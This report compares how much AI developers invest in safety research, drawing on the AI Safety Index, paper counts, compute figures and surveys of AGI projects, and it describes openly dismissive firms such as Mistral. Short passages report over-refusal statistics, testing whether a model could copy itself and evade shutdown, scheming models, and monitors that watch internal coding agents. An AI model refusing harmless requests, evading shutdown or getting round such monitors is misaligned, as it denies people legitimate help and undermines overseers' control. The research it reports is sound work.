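# Why AI developers differ in how much they prioritise safety research, and which of them dismiss it

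## What is safety work, and what does it cost a developer?

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to find and limit the harm they could cause. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the systems, which differ widely in how much money and attention they give it. A few have held back models or turned down contracts for safety reasons. Some argue openly that the work is unnecessary, and others do little of it without giving a reason.

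This report covers general-purpose AI, meaning chatbots, coding agents and other programs that can take on many kinds of task. A developer is any company, university group or other project that builds one, and the large companies are usually called "labs". People disagree about what counts as safety. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose keeping the word for accidents, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and using "security" for deliberate attacks. The International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 33 governments, includes both under safety. The wider meaning works better for comparing companies because the gravest worry, catastrophic risk, spans both categories. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or escapes human control, whether through somebody's misuse or through the system's own actions.

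### The companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the assessment twice a year.

- Anthropic, of San Francisco, makes the Claude models. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026.
- OpenAI, also of San Francisco, makes ChatGPT.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI division and makes Gemini.
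- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and builds models for use in its own apps.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, part of SpaceX since February 2026. Its model is Grok.
- Mistral, of Paris, is the leading European developer.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese company based in Hangzhou.
- Z.ai, of Beijing, used to go by the name Zhipu.
- Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, makes the Qwen models.

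Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the "leading labs", build the strongest public models. Mistral and the three Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and alter the models' parameters.

### Kinds of safety research

Alignment training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Developers usually train the model on examples of good answers, or have people compare its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) points out that this training can be expensive to repeat and may lag behind new ways of tricking the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method used earlier in training, which adds synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns. This improved the model's behaviour and had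 only a marginal effect on its general abilities.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some studies have found components in particular models that are active in refusing a request. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, this is evidence that some refusals depend on a separable part of the model, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

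Tests for dangerous abilities check whether a model could, for example, help someone break into computers or copy itself without permission. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Such a result gives a developer reason to restrict who may use the model.

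Monitoring means watching a system once it is running and stepping in when it misbehaves. One method is to check the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The experts who graded companies for the Index were doubtful about relying on this, because "detection is not prevention".

Work on robustness against misuse aims to make safeguards hold when people try to get round them. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 11 countries, gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons.

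### From research to practice

Safety practice is the set of rules and habits that connect a developer's safety research to its release decisions. A developer can publish good research and still ignore it when deciding what to release.

The main document in safety work is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from February 2026, covers risk reports, outside review of those reports and governance, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A system card is narrower and describes the abilities, tests and risks of the model it is published with. Outside testers may also find problems that a developer's staff missed. Anthropic, for example, runs private "bug bounty" programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting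 weaknesses in its models and its computer security.

These measures have little effect unless somebody can stop a release. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people responsible for revenue usually also make the final decision on safety. Anthropic's chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose much of the risk. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' consent.

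### Four costs

Safety work takes staff who could otherwise be improving or selling the product. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety in late November 2026. Most of the growth in hiring, however, is for other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Openings show whom a company wants to hire, not how many people already work on safety, but they give an idea of the other hiring priorities that compete with requests for more safety researchers.

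Computing power is the second scarce resource. Safety experiments run on the same chips as training and customers' requests, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of AI races, describes safety as a "computational and temporal burden" that slows development. The leading labs have a great deal of computing power but still want more. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and thinks Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and expects it to need more. A safety experiment on a full-sized model therefore displaces work that someone else in the company wanted done.

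Delay is easier to observe. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and said it could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

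By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. If growth at that rate came entirely from new models, a crude calculation suggests that a six-week delay would leave sales at any later date about 16% lower than they would otherwise have been. The true loss is probably much smaller, since existing models continue to attract customers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. Anthropic could also afford to wait, as it had about $131 billion. The same delay could be dangerous for a company with less money, and Sharma advises boards to work out before a launch how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts and staff pay.

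The fourth cost is revenue from sales that a developer refuses to make. Anthropic would not let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost the contract. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the courts have so far disagreed over that label. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue over some uses of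 its models, but it is weaker evidence about research on alignment or loss of control, because the dispute was not about that research.

### Safety that sells and safety that does not

Some safety research earns developers more than it costs. Businesses that use a model for their accounts or medical records want one that follows instructions, does not invent facts and cannot be tricked into leaking data. The training and testing that produce these qualities would be worth paying for even if developers were unconcerned about catastrophe.

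There is a complication, which researchers call the safety tax (or alignment tax): safety training can make a model worse at other things. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) offers an exact definition for reasoning ability. Let R₀ be a model's reasoning performance before safety training and R₁ its performance afterwards. Then

tax = max(0, R₀ − R₁),

so that a model which reasons as well as before, or better, has paid nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which training on human preferences weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Its definition says that safety training will "inevitably" have such a cost. That seems too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the loss as something that depends on the training method and on what one measures, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming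 that one must fall.

Over-refusal is a form of the tax that customers notice directly. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested a range of models on questions about 16 countries and found that instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. In some cases a model refused even though its internal probabilities matched the answers that people give, so the refusal left out information the model had. Larger models were not clearly better or worse, though the comparison covered only 17 models and could have missed a modest effect of size. Within two model families, refusals of this kind rose with each further stage of training, which suggests that developers can lower the tax by changing their methods. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and does little damage to general ability.

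Work on future catastrophic risk is less likely to pay for itself. Suppose a developer spends months testing whether its model could copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown. Customers get the same product they would have got without the test, unless the model can do this, in which case the developer has a reason to delay. Everyone, including rivals, benefits from avoiding a catastrophe, but only the developer that did the work pays for it. Song and colleagues note that certain safety advances bring little competitive edge for this sort of reason, and they hope developers will share them, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. A company's accounts also leave out any harm beyond what it can pay for, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

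A developer can therefore do well on the first kind of work and hardly attempt the second. The Index reports that Alibaba Cloud, for example, did better than expected on safety benchmarks and was more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour in its models. It also says the company has not published a safety framework, and describes complete reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI.

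Safety work and commercial work overlap. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, and the company has warned investors that misaligned behaviour could damage both. For a developer in that position, research on keeping AI under control protects its own business as well as the public. The strength of this commercial motive depends on how much the developer relies on its own models and whether it believes they might misbehave.

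### Words, promises and conduct

Evidence about a developer's priorities comes in three grades. The weakest is what its leaders say, because statements don't commit the developer to anything. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but this doesn't oblige Anthropic to act. Statements do show whether a developer is dismissive, meaning that it argues that safety concerns are mistaken. A developer that does little safety work without making that argument neglects safety, and only its conduct can show that.

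Promises lie in between, and some are more binding than others. A pause pledge is a developer's promise to stop training or releasing models if they reach a stated level of danger without adequate safeguards. These pledges are usually voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute finds that four of the nine companies have weakened or dropped theirs. A company's legal form is harder to change. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought the company had wide leeway in deciding whether it was meeting this duty. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when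 public benefit costs money.

Conduct means what a developer has actually given up for safety by moving staff, using chips, delaying launches or losing contracts. Developers sometimes do at least as much as they say they will. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company was playing down how much it would give up for safety, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model. The prospectus was written for investors, who may not want to hear that a company will forgo revenue. A company may instead play up its willingness to do so when it addresses prospective researchers or legislators.

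Companies' conduct is hard to observe because they choose what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor publicity about it. It sent all nine companies a questionnaire to fill the gaps, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it.

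## How much safety work does each developer do?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do far more visible safety work than other large developers. An expert panel, a count of research papers and a study of promises to the White House all put these three ahead of the rest. Developers seldom publish how many people and chips they devote to safety, so it is harder to tell which of the three does the most, or how the weakest companies compare with one another.

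### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. It has 37 indicators, each of them a set of facts about one aspect of a company's conduct, in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous abilities and the use of outside testers.
- Current Harms (9): how safely the models behave, serious incidents and military use.
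- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of a company's published framework.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, and positions on regulation.

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and the five questionnaires that came back. Seven outside experts then graded the nine companies. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. They graded only domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted their letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to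 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
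| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades are rounded down, so OpenAI gets a C although its score is only 0.02 short of a C+, and the Institute calls it a C+ elsewhere in the document. The numerical scores are therefore a better guide. The largest gap between companies ranked next to each other is 0.69, between Google DeepMind and Meta.

Even the leaders did poorly by the reviewers' standards. In Existential Safety, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and placed them above the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. No company has published a numerical estimate of how likely its control methods are to fail. None ran a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause serious harm. One of the reviewers, David Krueger of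 the University of Montreal, told the Future of Life Institute that the lack of progress towards credible safety plans was "scandalous".

Of the eight companies that were also in the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades this time and only Meta received a higher one. This is weak evidence that the four companies are doing less safety work, because the Institute has since added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new to the panel. A company could have lost marks for things the earlier edition did not cover.

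### Research and staff

Published research is the easiest kind of safety work to count. The Institute gave its reviewers a list of papers that could plausibly help reduce catastrophic risk. The list includes work on interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and ways for people to supervise AI that outperforms them. It leaves out system cards, papers on models making up facts, and research that mainly improves models' abilities.

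| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies have no papers on the list. The three leading labs wrote 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind comes from 2025 alone, and the two were nearly level in the first five months of 2026.

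Counting papers is a crude measure, because one paper may take a few weeks and another a year, and the totals are not adjusted for company size. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a site called AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The Institute's staff added later work and the papers of companies he had not tracked, and they may have used different criteria for what counts as safety research. OpenAI now publishes some of its research in short posts on a blog about alignment, including work on training agents to report their own misbehaviour. These posts could easily fall outside a count of papers.

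Staff numbers would be a better measure of effort, but only Z.ai gave one when the questionnaire asked each company how many full-time technical staff it had in teams that mainly do safety research. Z.ai reported more than ten people in a "Safety Center" that works on the immediate safety of its products, for example by stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. It has no papers on the list, so a company can employ safety staff without publishing research on catastrophic risk.

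Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named safety teams without saying how large they were. OpenAI's teams work on interpretability, on overseeing and controlling AI, and on models that scheme against their developers. Anthropic listed teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and "red teaming" (attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses). These lists show that the companies study a wide range of problems. The news in November that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety gives some idea of the scale of its work, but not the total number of people involved.

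The grading sheets also cover what companies do to catch misbehaviour by models that their own staff use, which is a fair test of whether safety research reaches practice. OpenAI monitors its standard internal coding agents with a second model that reads each agent's whole conversation, including its written reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against what the user wanted or break the company's security rules. Anthropic has promised to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems. Google DeepMind has committed to adding safeguards if it judges that internal use would otherwise pose an unacceptable risk.

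Meta has promised to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use. Z.ai said in its questionnaire that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days and watches for suspicious output as it appears, but it has no public plan. The Institute found no public plan at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral either. OpenAI gives the strongest evidence because it describes a system already in operation, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly describe what they will do.

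### Support for outside researchers

Academics and independent researchers often lack the money and access to study the strongest models. All three leading labs provide mentors for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship, with four months of funding and supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI give researchers credit to use their models, usually about $1,000 at Anthropic and up to $1,000 at OpenAI.

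OpenAI and Google DeepMind give larger sums. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A Google DeepMind fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year, and recipients may also get access to the company's models and research infrastructure. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion due within a year of March 2026. AI resilience includes independent testing and basic safety research, but the Foundation has not said how much of the money will go to them.

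Access to a model matters as much as money for some kinds of research. Before a release, OpenAI lets some outside testers use a version that has not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so they can see what the model could do for somebody who removed its safeguards. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind gave testers a model that still had that training but had the relevant filters switched off, so they could learn less about its underlying abilities.

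The Institute found no grants or mentoring for outside safety researchers at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies. Meta did give outside testers early access to versions of its Muse Spark model. Mistral and the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can study. Outsiders can examine Alibaba Cloud's Qwen far more closely than Anthropic's Claude, for example. DeepSeek also publishes copies of models saved partway through training, which let researchers see how a behaviour develops. These releases help safety research, but they are weak evidence of how much a company prioritises it, because the company would probably have released the models anyway.

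### Computing power

In a rare published figure, Anthropic estimated that safety work took up about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took up about 12%.

The 6% figure is hard to interpret without one from a competitor, though it sounds low for the company that leads the Index. The estimate covers one week and depends on what Anthropic classes as safety work. Some safety research also needs few chips. Searching a finished model for the components that make it refuse requests can take a team months, but far less computing power than a single large training run. The share of staff who work on safety could well be higher than 6%, and may have grown since July, given the transfers in November.

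The percentage also can't be converted into dollars. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the 6% applies only to research and development. The estimate may become easier to check. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced its new metrics, that it planned to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company to verify such numbers.

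OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people, and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. It disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it never got anything close to the promised compute.

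OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and by these accounts the team's allocation was always far below a fifth. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. The team published a study of how a weaker model could control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. One source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

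The newsletter Tech Brew later relayed a report by The New Yorker that the team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of them may also have spoken to The New Yorker. Still, Leike complained publicly about the shortage, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. The team very likely got much less computing power than its members had expected.

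Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear, because the wording was so loose. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. It also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of what the company had three years later. So the promise was far more generous in 2023, when the team existed, than it would be now.

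In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20% figure, saying that new safety monitoring added about that much to the computing power it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring helps to catch models that misbehave, whereas the Superalignment team was looking for ways to build models that would not. The figure does show that OpenAI will now devote substantial computing power to safety, but it cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research computing and may not include monitoring.

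### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that leaves less room for judgement than the Index. Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing their models, protecting them from theft and studying risks to society. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and scored each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. They accepted only evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

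OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. The average was 53.3%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13.3%. OpenAI scored only one indicator out of 30 more than Anthropic, which scored one more than Google. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, so we can learn almost nothing from differences this small.

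The larger differences are more informative, but they partly reflect what a company sells. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking sound and images as AI-generated, many of them because they had no model that produced either. Companies also lost points for not describing how they protect their models' parameters, including some that largely did not develop models. The average score for that commitment was only 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9%, which is too high to fit the scores they report for individual companies.) A low total for a business such as Salesforce or Palantir is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than the same total for a company that trains large models.

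Few of the indicators concern safety research itself. One that comes close is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer, passed. OpenAI ranked first overall without passing this test, which suggests that the total depends more on how many subjects a company covers than on how much power its safety staff have.

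### What the measures miss

These comparisons reward companies for disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 if it had published nothing, whether or not it had done anything. The Index shares this weakness, and the Institute could not verify what companies told it. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the questionnaire. That may have contributed, although the reviewers also had serious complaints about its products.

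To test how much this matters, one can drop Information Sharing, the Index's domain for openness, which makes up a sixth of the overall score, and average the other five domains. The companies stay in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were only 0.01 apart, can no longer be separated. The leading labs' advantage therefore does not come only from their marks for openness. But the other domains also depend on published evidence, so the test removes only part of the bias.

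Private work is harder to measure, because even outsiders with good access may be unable to report what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let independent evaluators examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An outside audit of safety research would probably face similar limits, since many of the experiments also reveal how a company builds its models.

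The Index also rests on the judgement of a few people, whose individual grades are confidential. But a rough calculation suggests that one eccentric reviewer could not have produced the order at the top. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company by a full letter, the company's score rises by 0.2 in that domain and by about 0.03 overall. It would take eight such changes to close the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and more than twenty to lift Meta to third place.

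A bias shared by all the reviewers would distort the results more. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Some of the reviewers also campaign. Krueger initiated a prominent public statement on AI risks, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that lobbies for regulation. A panel of people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe would surely have given Existential Safety less weight.

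The Institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. The Institute also has ties to two of the companies it graded. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015, and Jaan Tallinn, one of its own founders, was an early investor in Anthropic, which scored highest. There is no sign that any of this affected the grades, which came from outside reviewers chosen partly for having no conflicts of interest, and xAI failed. Still, Tallinn's investment is a reason to look for other evidence before concluding that Anthropic does the most safety work.

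The campaigning has probably lowered grades overall more than it has changed their order. A reviewer who thinks nobody has a credible plan for controlling advanced AI will mark every company down. The order could be less accurate where a company's opinions count as evidence, as they do in Information Sharing. Mistral's leaders play down the risk of catastrophe, and the company may have lost marks for this, regardless of how much safety work it does. It would have ranked near the bottom anyway, because it has published no safety framework and has no papers on the list.

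### Where the rankings agree

Only four developers appear in the Index, the list of papers and the White House study. For Google, the White House score covers the whole company and the other two figures cover Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Index score | Safety papers | White House score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 28 | 83.3% |
| Google | 2.01 | 40 | 76.7% |
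| Meta | 1.32 | 9 | 66.7% |

Meta is last of the four on every measure. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate results would be, because the Index reviewers saw the list of papers. They also used material from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, so its ratings would not be a fully independent check either. The White House study is the best confirmation that the gap between the leading labs and Meta is real, because different researchers conducted it using a different scoring method and earlier evidence.

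The order of the top three depends on the measure. Anthropic leads on the Index and on papers, while OpenAI is ahead by one indicator in the White House study. Google DeepMind has published many more safety papers than OpenAI but scores lower on the Index, partly because the reviewers rated its governance lower. Anthropic has the best claim to first place. Whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on whether one cares more about research or governance.

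The bottom five are harder to compare, since none of them made the commitments to the White House and only Alibaba Cloud has any papers on the list. That leaves the Index, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finish ahead of xAI. They lead because of Current Harms, a domain that largely grades how models behave and what damage they have done. Without it, all three would score roughly 0.7, so there would be no good reason to say that any of them does more safety work than the others. DeepSeek and Mistral would still trail, at about 0.4 or less.

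## Which developers openly dismiss safety concerns, and how good are their arguments?

Mistral dismisses safety concerns more openly than any other large AI developer. Meta also dismissed them openly until its AI leadership changed in 2025. But hardly anyone who runs an AI project rejects all safety work. Most sceptics reject the idea that AI could wipe out humanity or escape human control, but accept that it can do other kinds of harm. Their arguments vary in quality, and the claim that present methods cannot produce anything dangerous has become the least convincing.

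### Two surveys of AI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to list every project in the world that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45. Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72. They read what each project had published and gave it one of four codes for its engagement with safety:

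- Active: the project has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- Moderate: its members acknowledge safety issues but have no dedicated efforts to address them.
- Dismissive: its members argue that safety concerns are incorrect or misguided.
- Unspecified: the researchers found too little to judge.

They also applied these codes to the 45 projects from 2017 and to 25 others that were running then but were missing from the first survey.

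| Code | The 45 projects in the 2017 survey | All 70 projects known from 2017 | The 72 projects of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |

In 2020, researchers could find a stance on safety for only 34 of the 72 AGI projects they examined. Four of those 34 were dismissive. All four were private companies, each with no more than about 30 people working on AGI.

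- Cerenaut Research, of Australia, published a blog post in 2019 saying that its members were not worried about "runaway 'paperclip maximizers'". The phrase refers to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips destroys everything else to make more. The post argued that groups which warn of existential risk may do more harm than good, by distracting people from the damage AI is already doing.
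- Numenta, of the United States, models its AI on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Its leader, Jeff Hawkins, wrote in 2015: "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues that a machine copied from the neocortex would have no urge to survive or dominate, because those urges come from older parts of the brain.
- Celestial Intellect Cybernetics, of Turkey, runs a project called Omega. Its founder, Eray Özkural, called AGI risk "comical" and a "schizophrenic delusion" in 2017. The description of a podcast on which he appeared adds that he thinks people who warn of it are capturing research budgets and trying to stop their opponents from building AI.
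- Sanctuary AI, of Canada, builds humanoid robots. Its co-founder Suzanne Gildert said in a video interview that it was "better to have more intelligence in the world", and that she saw AGI as a mirror held up to civilisation and not as a threat.

Cerenaut and Hawkins offer reasons that one can examine. Gildert expresses a hope, and Özkural mostly an insult.

The figure of four is probably too low, because Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had any dedicated safety effort, even if its leaders also argued that safety concerns were mistaken. Richard Loosemore of Susaro had called a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent", but Susaro also promised to build an unprecedented degree of safety into its systems, so it counted as active. The founder of another company, Monad, wrote that nobody needs to think about safety if they create AGI properly, and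 the researchers coded Monad as moderate. Adding these two would bring the number to six out of 34.

The standard for "active" was also low. Cyc, a project to give computers common sense, met it because its software explains its conclusions in a way that experts can check. That is useful, but very different from research on keeping a very capable AI under control.

Academic projects engaged with safety less often than corporate ones. Five of the 13 purely academic projects were active or moderate on safety (38%), against 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones (45%). The gap would have closed if one more academic project had engaged, so it is weak evidence by itself, although Baum reported a difference in the same direction in 2017. The projects' goals seem to have mattered more. Of those that aimed only to benefit humanity, 11 out of 20 engaged with safety (55%), compared with 4 out of 11 of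 those that aimed only to advance knowledge (36%). The researchers coded no academic projects as dismissive, and academics who ignored safety generally did so without arguing about it.

These surveys are a poor guide to the industry today. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not exist in 2020. The researchers also left out most projects that used deep learning, the method behind all the leading models, unless their developers said they were trying to build AGI.

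### Mistral

The Future of Life Institute finds that Mistral has been "the most dismissive of frontier AI risk" of the nine companies in its 2026 Index. Its evidence is a series of statements by Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive. In a 2024 interview he called the debate about existential risk "ill defined" and said it had little scientific evidence behind it. He was equally doubtful that language models could help anybody make biological weapons.

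In April 2024 Mensch went further and questioned whether AGI was a sensible idea. He described other technology leaders' interest in it as a "very religious" fascination, according to Fortune (2024). He said the whole rhetoric of AGI was about creating God, and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in it. This is a poor argument, because some engineers may well have quasi-religious motives, but those motives are not evidence of what they can or cannot build.

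By 2026 he was talking less about whether powerful AI was possible and more about his competitors:

- In February he said that extreme risks were "still science fiction" and that warnings about them were often "distraction tactics". The real danger, in his view, was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and the companies giving the warnings controlled the tools that could exert it.
- In June he accused American companies of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation, he argued in franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), to stop competitors from catching up.
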